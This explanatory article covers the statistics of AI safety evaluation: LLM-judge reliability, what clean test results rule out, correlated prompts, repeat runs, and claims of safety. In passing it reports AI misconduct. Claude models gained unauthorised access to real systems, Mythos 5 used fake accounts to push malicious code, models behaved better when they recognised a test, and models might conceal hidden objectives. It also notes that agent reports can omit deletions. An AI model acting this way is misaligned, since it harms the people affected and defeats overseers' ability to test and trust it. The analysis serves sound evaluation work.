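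Making a judge more repeatable can make it more dependent on the wording of its prompt. Suppose a judge picks answer A 60% of the time with one wording and 40% with another. At temperature zero, it might pick A every time with the first wording and never with the second. Repeat runs would then agree perfectly, even though switching the wording would always change the judge's choice.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 48 wordings of the same instructions. Lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6 27B from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%. But the paper's measure of how much the verdict depended on wording rose nearly fivefold, and the increase also appeared on new questions and new wordings.

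They then tested whether steadier verdicts led to better decisions. The judge compared each pair of answers four times, using two wordings and both orders, and abstained unless one verdict had the most votes. Lowering the temperature raised the share of 2–2 splits from 19% to 39%. At temperature zero, nearly all the splits occurred because the judge every time chose whichever answer came first. Its preference for the first position had become more consistent, so each answer got two votes when the order was reversed.

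Whether the decisions improved depends on how the tester treats those splits. Accuracy fell by an estimated 1.9 points if they count as abstentions, and rose by an estimated 8.0 points if a coin toss settles them. Both intervals include zero, but the 9.8-point gap between the two rules is statistically clear. Wrong decisions fell by 12.8 points under the abstention rule, so the lower temperature helps when a mistake is much worse than passing a case to a person. Gemma 4 31B, the other judge in the experiment, had few splits at either temperature, and its accuracy barely changed.

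### Reliability statistics that describe the test items

Educational testers use statistics that estimate reliability from a single round of scoring, without needing correct labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tests three of them. The best known, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, an internal-consistency statistic, was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct labels. A perfect judge would therefore score about the same as Haiku did, so 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

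The error-free labels scored only 0.54 to 0.68 and 0.75 to 0.85 on the other two statistics, even though these look like the probability of a correct pass or fail decision. The experiment used one judge and 13 questions, but the main argument doesn't depend on the sample. With one judge and one prompt, these statistics can't separate the judge's errors from differences among the answers and checklist items.

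Comparing the verdicts with correct labels revealed a fault that the three statistics could not show. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present.

### When agreement with people is misleading

High agreement with human labels does not rule out these problems. A judge that labels a reply safe whenever it contains an apology can agree with the labels often if most safe replies contain one and few unsafe replies do. Suppose a validation set has 100 safe replies, 90 with an apology, and 100 unsafe replies, 10 with an apology. This judge would agree with the labels 90% of the time.

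Chen and colleagues measured how well surface features alone can predict the labels in public validation sets. On four sets of paired answers, simple predictors that used features such as length and punctuation matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench was meant to keep a preference for length from helping, but choosing the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of its pairs. A judge could therefore get part of its agreement with the labels from such shortcuts, though these results don't show that judges do.

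Average agreement also doesn't show that the same cases are hard for people and judges. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared expert ratings of news summaries with those of seven open models. The experts' and models' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.69, but how hard their ratings were to predict correlated at only 0.09.

A tester can fix a confounded validation set by adding the missing combinations, here unsafe replies with an apology and safe replies without one, until the apology no longer predicts the label. RM-Bench similarly presents every answer in three styles, and the surface predictors did worst on it, at 54.7%. The tester should then report the judge's accuracy separately for each combination, because an overall figure is most likely to hide errors on unsafe replies with an apology.

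## How much evidence a clean safety test carries

If a judge marks none of 300 replies as unsafe, the model could still fail in up to about 1% of similar uses, or 10,000 times in a million. That limit assumes the judge catches every failure, and it rises to 2% if the judge misses half. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. A larger test helps most when the extra trials use new prompts, because rerunning the same prompts gives less information about the average failure rate.

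### What zero failures rule out

In each trial of a safety test, the model answers one prompt and the judge gives one verdict. Suppose the model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the trials are independent and the judge is always right. The chance of no failure is 1 − *p* in one trial and (1 − *p*)ⁿ in *n* trials. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

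(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. For any large test with no failures, the limit is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower. It applies to other uses only if the test prompts resemble those uses.

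*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to public safety tests. A clean result on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one failure in 174 uses. A model that fails once in every 1,000 prompts would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight collections Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

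### Dividing by the judge's sensitivity

Real judges miss some failures. If a judge with sensitivity *s* grades replies from a model that fails at rate *p*, it flags at least a share *s* × *p* of them. A clean result on 300 replies limits the flagged share to about 1%, so the true failure rate could be as high as 1% divided by *s*.

| Judge sensitivity | Upper limit from 300 clean replies | Failures in a million uses | Clean replies needed for a 1% limit |
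|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 12,500 | 373 |
| 50% | 2% | 20,000 | 598 |

False alarms don't weaken this limit, because they can only add to the flagged share. They do matter when a tester allows a few flags before failing a model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the general rule for a judge with false-alarm rate *f*:

tolerated flagged rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × tolerated failure rate

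If the tolerated failure rate is 1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a model failing at exactly the tolerated rate would have 2.78% of its replies flagged. Even if all of 300 replies were harmless, the judge should flag about six, and it would flag none only 0.2% of the time. A result with no flags would therefore be suspicious, because it would suggest that the judge's error rates had changed since the tester measured them.

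*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from a calibration set, which contains replies labelled by both people and the judge. These estimates are uncertain. If the judge catches 80 of 100 replies that people labelled unsafe, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 72%, which raises the limit from 1.25% to 1.4%. The 1.4% limit combines two 95% limits, either of which could be wrong, so its confidence level is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, not 95%.

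### Why sensitivity may not carry over

A judge's measured sensitivity is an average over the unsafe replies in the calibration set. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe replies written as plain instructions but only 50% of those written as stories. If a tenth of the unsafe replies in the calibration set are stories, the measured sensitivity is 86%, and 300 clean replies give a limit of about 1.2%. But if the model under test writes all its unsafe replies as stories, the correct sensitivity is 50% and the limit is 2%.

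A presentation effect can thus weaken a safety claim without changing any verdict in the test. When Eiras and colleagues tested the HarmBench judge, its sensitivity fell from 88% to 64% on stories, which would raise the limit from about 1.1% to 1.6%.

Sensitivity can also depend on which model wrote the replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the model under attack, with many judges performing close to random guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found similar differences when judges marked answers as correct or incorrect. Fiedler used Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects. A J of zero means the judge does no better than guessing.

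On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The judge Mistral Large had a similar gap, at 0.38 against 0.09, so leniency towards a related model can't be the whole explanation. On mathematics questions, the gaps between Qwen's and Gemma 3's answers were small enough to be chance. Testing the judges only on mathematics, or only on Qwen's answers, would not have revealed the problem.

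A clean result makes the judge's sensitivity harder to check, because the test contains no known unsafe replies from the model. One solution is to take unsafe replies from other models, rewrite them in the style of the model under test, and have people confirm that they are still unsafe. The judge's sensitivity on these rewritten replies is a better estimate than one from an unrelated calibration set. It can still be wrong if the model fails in ways that the rewritten replies don't include.

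### How far a clean result should change belief

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a test result should change a tester's mind, which the upper limit does not show. The ratio compares how probable the result would be under two rival failure rates. Suppose a model fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. The chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A tester who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, barely down from 50%.

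If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the chance of a clean result is 0.54% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower, a ratio of 0.07. The same tester should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

| Rival failure rates | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result | Probability of the higher rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
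| 1% or 0.5% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 7.4% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 59.4% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 94.9% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the judge misses failures. If it misses half of them, failure rates of 1% and 0.5% look like 0.5% and 0.25%, so after a clean result the probability that the true rate is 1% is 21% instead of 7%.

The ratio compares only the two failure rates the tester chose, 1% and 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts would be unusual even at 0.5%, so a much lower rate would explain it better than either. A judge that misses most failures could also produce a clean result.

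One failure is not always stronger evidence than none. A tester comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5% would expect about five failures at the first rate and about three at the second, so a single failure favours the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the expected numbers are a half and a quarter, so a single failure favours the higher rate and changes the odds more than a clean result would.

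Kaur calculates the crossing point at which a clean result and a single failure carry equal evidence in opposite directions. When the lower rate is half the higher one, this happens at

higher rate ≈ ln 2 ÷ *n*

With 520 prompts, a clean result and exactly one failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 0.133%, the crossing point. The clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 1.4, and one failure multiplies them by the same factor. When the higher rate is above 0.133%, the clean result is the stronger evidence. When it is above about 0.27%, even one failure favours the lower rate. The crossing point falls as the number of prompts grows, to about 0.0007% for 100,000 prompts.

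A failure that the tester can reproduce proves that the model can produce that output, and a clean result can't disprove this. That can matter more than the average failure rate when producing the output even once would do great harm.

The amount of evidence a tester needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. If the lower rate is again half the higher one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

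### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

A clean result is informative only if unsafe models are less likely than safe ones to produce it. A judge that never flags anything passes every model, safe or unsafe, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can be much more informative than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign doesn't succeed against a model, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus safe is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. If unsafe models fail 0.1% of the prompts on a fixed list and safe models fail 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

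If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, it fails against 10% and 15% respectively. The ratio of those failure rates is 0.67, so a failed campaign is only weak evidence that a model is safe. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both, its failure provides no evidence. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a test informative by itself. These percentages are hypothetical.

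To measure how often a test catches unsafe models, a tester needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous behaviour. Running the full test on this model checks the prompts and the judge together. If the positive control passes, the test can't support a claim that another model is safe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The tester also needs to know how often the test flags acceptable models, which is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable.

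### When 520 prompts are worth 150

The calculations so far multiply the chances from separate trials, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Trials are independent if, once you know the model's failure rate, knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict another. Three hundred rewordings of one request aren't independent, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others.

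Survey researchers correct for such groups with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a within-group correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The test provides about as much evidence as 150 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modeling the correlation statistically for the final figure.

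The size of a red-team campaign is also easy to overstate. According to Kaur, an expert who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or random seed and no information shared between the two.

The judge's errors can be correlated as well. If the judge tends to miss harmful content in stories, and the model answers a group of prompts with stories, the judge may miss every failure in that group.

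### Prompts that fail on a later run

Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once may get an unsafe one later. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on the same 90 prompts at temperature zero, running each prompt three times and then 100 times. For every model, more prompts had failed at least once after 100 runs than after three.

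More runs give each prompt more chances to fail, so some decline is expected, but the average failure rate should not depend on the number of runs. Yet Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 in the short test and failed in 19.5% of runs in the long one. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because a reply that avoided the request without clearly refusing it earned half a point in the short test but counted as a full failure in the long one. Under the short test's scoring, Gemma would get about 0.876 on the long test, which leaves a gap of about 0.10 unexplained. Broadwater's results are good evidence that three runs can miss intermittent failures, but the difference between the two scores overstates the effect of adding runs.

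In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When each model gave only its most likely reply, four of the five gave harmful replies to between 0.3% and 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, the same four models each gave at least one harmful reply to between 17.9% and 74.0% of the requests.

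With so many samples, the judge's false alarms matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. The true percentages may therefore be lower.

The study also uses importance sampling to measure rare failures with fewer samples. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure rate near 1 in 10,000, whereas ruling out that rate by ordinary sampling takes about 30,000 clean trials. The method requires access to the model's weights and still relies on the judge.

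In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search through the possible replies to one prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. If the judge is right about those replies, the true failure rate is at least this total. The method can prove that a model is unsafe to some degree, but if the search finds no harmful replies, the lower bound is zero, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

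### More prompts or more runs

Whether to test more prompts or rerun the same ones depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of trials. Model A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while Model B has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result, 300 prompts run once | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Chance of a clean result, 30 prompts run 10 times | 74.0% | 4.9% |
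| Share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 runs | 1% | 63% |

Both tests use 300 trials, but the one with only 30 prompts will usually miss Model A's failures. For estimating the average failure rate, new prompts are always at least as good as repeat runs. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives a short derivation of a similar result. For *T* replies in total and *M* replies per prompt, the variance of the average is

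(*M* × variance between prompts + variance within prompts) ÷ *T*

With *T* fixed, this is smallest when *M* is 1, provided that new prompts are available and cost nothing extra.

The advantage of new prompts is greatest when prompts differ a lot. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test scored without a judge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in the estimated score to differences between questions. In safety tests, even rewording a prompt can make a large difference. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Running the original wording a thousand times would almost certainly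 have produced no harmful replies.

Repeat runs can distinguish Models A and B, which look the same when every prompt runs once. Someone who can retry each request 100 times would get a failure on 63% of prompts with Model B but only 1% with Model A. Repeats are also useful when the tester cares about a few specific prompts or has no new ones. A hundred clean runs of one prompt limit its failure rate to about 3%, but they don't limit the rate for any other prompt.

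Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a single run gives an unrepresentative result. Four models answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and a judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the prompt's most common label 92.5% of the time. When Larsen compared one run with the most common label from five at the same temperature, the figure was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

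The most common label is a poor target for a safety test, though, because it can still be "refusal" for a prompt that leads to harmful help in four of 20 runs. Some of the variation also came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to the replies for nine of those prompts.

Mixing new tasks with repeat runs can work well when the question concerns a fixed list of tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs between the two on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. When repeat runs of the same task agreed, their method could give a narrower confidence interval. On average, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. But repeat runs can't show how a model would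 handle requests outside the list.

Reports of repeated tests need to make clear whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 of the prompts had produced harmful responses. This puts the share of prompts affected between 0.33% and 3.09%. The share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful is more relevant to users, but Anthropic didn't report it.

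### Setting the pass mark first

A tester can turn an upper limit into a pass or a fail only by comparing it with a tolerance. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a fault detector on a simulated decision system, with no language model involved. In runs without planted faults, they counted how many of the 20 components with enough data the detector consistently marked as faulty.

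Before the test, the researchers decided that the detector would pass if the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate was no more than 20%. It raised no false alarms on the 20 components, so the limit was 13.9% and the detector passed. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would have been a fail, and a pass would have required at least 29 components without a false alarm. If the researchers had chosen the tolerance after seeing the limit, they could have decided whether the detector passed.

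Setting the rule in advance also lets a tester calculate how strict it is. One false alarm among the 20 components would have raised the limit to 21.6%, above the 20% tolerance, so the detector could pass only with no false alarms. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 5%, well within the tolerance, would have passed 36% of the time. A 20% tolerance would be far too high for dangerous replies from a chatbot. The tolerance there should depend on how many failures are likely over the expected number of uses and how much harm each could do.

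Zhu and Chang also decided in advance to base the pass on the 20 components, not on the 54 combinations of component and demand level. Most components appeared under several levels of demand, and the 54 combinations also produced no false alarms. Treating them as independent would have lowered the limit to 5.4%, but results from the same component may be correlated.

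## From the tested cases to a claim of safety

A clean result covers only the prompts a tester ran, on one version of a model in one set-up. Calling the model safe extends that result to other prompts, other conditions and real consequences, so the claim depends on assumptions the test did not check. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, divide the reasoning behind such a claim into five steps: the risk, the instrument that measures it, the evidence, the scope of the claim and the decision. Each step needs its own argument, and a bigger sample can't make up for a weak argument at any step other than the evidence.

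The three work at Microsoft, and they draw on experience and 12 illustrative products instead of an experiment. Their paper is useful for finding missing assumptions, but there is no evidence yet that people who follow it make better decisions.

### One clean result, step by step

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains customers' servers, and wants to let a new version work without human approval. The company gives the new version 300 tasks on test servers. An LLM judge reads the agent's report on each task and marks all 300 as safe.

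| Step | In this case | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agent deletes or changes customers' data without permission | No other harm matters as much |
| Instrument | A judge reads the agent's own reports | The reports are accurate and complete, and the judge recognises unsafe conduct |
| Evidence | No flags in 300 tasks | The tasks are independent, and no results are missing |
| Claim | The agent damages data in at most about 1% of tasks | Customers' tasks resemble the test tasks, and the agent behaves the same way on live servers |
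| Decision | Release the agent without human approval | The remaining risk is acceptable |

The main weakness of the company's test is that the judge reads only what the agent says it did. Palia and colleagues distinguish this account from the action the agent requested, the system's response, the resulting change, and whether the user had authorised that change. If the agent deleted current log files along with old ones but mentioned only the old ones, even a perfect judge would pass the report. Comparing the servers before and after each task would reveal the deletion, and checking the deletion against the customer's instructions would show whether the agent had permission. These checks need tools built for the product, so testers often settle for reading the transcript.

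The decision depends on figures from outside the test. If the judge catches 80% of unsafe reports, up to 1.25% of tasks could damage data, or 625 out of 50,000 tasks a year. That may be tolerable if a backup restores the files within minutes, but not if the loss is permanent.

Palia and colleagues advise testers to begin with the decision and work back to the evidence it requires. They end each record with a short statement of what the evidence supports. For this company it might read:

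The test partly supports the claim that this version of the agent, with these tools and permissions, seldom damages data on tasks like these. The test does not show what the agent does on live servers, or when its reports are incomplete. The company should keep requiring human approval for deletions, and repeat the test when the model, tools or permissions change.

### Unrepresentative inputs

The 1% limit applies only to tasks like the 300 in the test. Suppose the agent damages data in 0.1% of tasks with clear instructions and 10% of tasks with ambiguous ones. If all the test tasks have clear instructions, the company will see no failures 74% of the time. But if a fifth of customers' tasks are ambiguous, the failure rate across their tasks is 2.1%, about twice the limit.

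Before release, the company has no real tasks to sample. After release, privacy rules may stop it from reading them, and Palia and colleagues warn that anonymised or synthetic substitutes can lose important details. Red-teamers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, so the failure rate they find overstates the rate in ordinary use. If they find no failures, that result applies only to attackers with similar knowledge, methods and patience.

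A search of past transcripts can also leave out some that it should cover. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, including one with a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but four are too few to show how many similar incidents it would miss.

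### A measure of the wrong property

A test can accurately measure something that doesn't predict the harm. In one example from Palia and colleagues, a security assistant correctly summarises the scans it ran but never scans the most important machines. A judge that rates the summaries for accuracy would pass them all.

Refusal rates can mislead in the same way. A model may refuse every openly harmful request but provide the same help when someone splits the request into innocent-looking parts. Kaur compares such measures to surrogate endpoints in medicine, where a trial measures a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks. A surrogate supports a claim about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. A tester who relies on refusal rates therefore needs separate evidence that models with higher rates do less harm in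 use, because a judge's stability doesn't show this.

### Training towards the test

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies this law to both benchmark scores and safety training. Test prompts may leak into the training data, or developers may train a model on the failures they found. If the company's agent fails 12 tasks, is trained on them and then passes, it may have become more careful or merely learned those 12 tasks. The company needs to test it on new tasks of the same kind to find out which.

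Training can also fit a model to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a developer uses the same judge for training rewards and the final safety test, and this judge tends to miss harm in stories, as the HarmBench judge did. Training would then reward the model for putting harmful content into stories, and the model would pass more of the final test without becoming safer. The final test should use prompts and a judge that were not used in training.

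Ulurmak and Kurban offer the parallel between benchmarks and safety training as a way to organise the research, not as proof of a shared cause. A rising score can also reflect real improvement. But they cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the leading models scored too close together for the test to distinguish them well. The share with this much saturation was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, so replacing an old test gives only limited protection.

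### A changed model or product

A product built on a model can have the model's weakness but fail at a different rate than the model did in testing. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. A model that sometimes follows them is more dangerous in an assistant that can read and send email. But if the assistant asks the user to approve every message, many of the same failures become harmless. Palia and colleagues therefore want testers to explain which parts of the system have changed and why the old result should still apply.

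A safeguard may also fail without the company noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. According to the post, Anthropic then retrospectively worsened its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A safety test with a working classifier would have shown little about the product during those months.

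Some changes make no measurable difference. Vohra and Ravikiran had to test models' hiring decisions both as text and as function calls to learn that the gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in each format.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. In an audit published in September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran measured whether five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could tell the difference. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for.

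In the transparent version of the audit, the candidates' applications differed only in the name or a minor detail such as a hobby. The models identified these requests as fairness tests 100% of the time when given a list of possible purposes, and 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

In the camouflaged version, the applications also differed in quality. The models chose "fairness test" from the list for 70% of these requests but mentioned it unprompted for only 2%. The 70% probably reflects the list more than real recognition, because the models also chose that answer for 74% of the placebo requests, which contained no comparison between groups.

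These figures are good evidence that current models can recognise a transparent bias audit, but weaker evidence about how they behave. A model's later statement about a request doesn't establish what influenced its original answer, and nobody validated the keyword rule that sorted the free-form answers. In the transparent requests, the models gave all the candidates tied ranks even when only a hobby differed, so the ties could come from recognising a test or simply from seeing otherwise identical applications.

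A clean result can show much less if the model recognises tests. In the worst case, the model never fails when it recognises a test, and it never mistakes ordinary use for a test. If it recognises 89% of the prompts, only 11% of the trials are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate from 300 clean trials rises from 1% to about 9%. The limit hardly changes if the model recognises 2% of the prompts, and the test sets no limit if it recognises all of them.

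A model's recognition that it is being tested can also make an improvement hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or recognition of the test explains the difference. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if training explains it, but may not if recognition does. A tester could try to separate the two explanations by varying how realistic the scenario is and checking whether bad behaviour returns as recognition falls.

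Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for simulated ones. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack systems it would otherwise leave alone. The intrusions were real, but they are uncertain evidence of what Claude would do if it knew its targets were real.

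### Whether behavioural tests can rule out hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and conceals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of behavioural testing can establish that a model doesn't have one. If a model conceals its objective throughout a test, its record looks the same as that of a model without one, so a clean result is not evidence either way.

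How far this argument applies depends on how reliably the model can conceal its goal. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and suppose a model without one always passes.

| Chance that the test exposes a hidden objective | Belief after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

Behavioural tests can therefore be strong evidence against objectives that a model conceals badly. But the tester has to know how often the test would expose such an objective, and adding prompts may not help. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the prompts together can reveal. Three hundred prompts might then provide little more evidence than one trial.

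Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural testing sufficient to show that a model meets limits on bias, is robust to specified inputs, or has a capability. They object to using it to show that a model has no hidden objectives, doesn't deceive, or could not cause a catastrophe. They call assurance "fragile" when an independent party can't reproduce the check, or when the evidence doesn't support the claim.

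To find out whether regulation relies on such assurance, they surveyed 21 governance instruments, including laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the access to a model that its accepted evidence presupposes with the access that independent evaluators normally have:

- Three are red, meaning that evaluators lack the necessary access at scale. These are the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB-53 and that law's vetoed predecessor, SB-1047.
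- Sixteen are amber, meaning that special access arrangements could partly close the gap.
- Singapore's framework is part green and part amber, because it mostly makes claims that outsiders can test.
- A United Nations resolution has no rating.

The ratings depend heavily on interpretation. According to Seth and Sankarapu's summary, SB-53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer the requirement to establish that a model has no hidden objectives from what they think would make such a description meaningful. They also checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text, and they acknowledge that regulators may have deliberately chosen to check a company's procedures instead of its results. The survey is stronger evidence that regulation rarely requires inspecting a model's internals than that the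 21 instruments require something impossible.

Their remedy is to add internal evidence, such as results from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They propose a pilot in which an outside evaluator, working in a secure computing environment, would reproduce three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters internal activity, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

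The pilot would not settle the question that motivates it, because it covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of examples, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objective can't be checked this way. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that a probe could respond to something other than the property it is meant to detect, though they hope that agreement among the three kinds of evidence would make this less likely. Parts of the pilot are feasible now for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models.

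They would substantially revise their view if any of three things happened within two or three years:

- Existing evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.
- Pilots show that internal evidence separates aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do.
- Oversight bodies accept evidence about a company's procedures as sufficient for the claims now rated red.

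The first condition is the most relevant, but it leaves out the objectives that evaluators miss. The second would undermine the proposed remedy without improving behavioural tests, and the third concerns what regulators accept rather than what is true. A more direct experiment would plant hidden objectives in some models and test whether evaluators can find them without being told which models have them. Seth and Sankarapu cite a game of this kind in which teams with interpretability tools did better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

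### The case for narrow tests

Much of the value of narrow tests doesn't depend on ruling out hidden objectives. A tester can find a fault without a representative sample or a failure rate. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with a chemical weapon just once. One confirmed case is enough to justify restricting access, however rare such replies are.

Narrow tests also catch regressions, or faults introduced by a new version. Suppose the old version of the server agent passed all 300 tasks and the new one fails six. If the two versions were equally reliable, the probability of all six changes going in the same direction would be about 3% (exact McNemar test). The company should investigate before release, even if the tasks don't represent customers' work.

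A clean result can rule out common failures too. Kaur compares AI testing with medicine, where some early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but required them to be registered in advance and large enough to support the claim. On this view, the right response to an overstated safety result is to narrow the claim or improve the test. Kaur concludes that when harms are too rare for any feasible test to detect, the case for safety must rest on other evidence.

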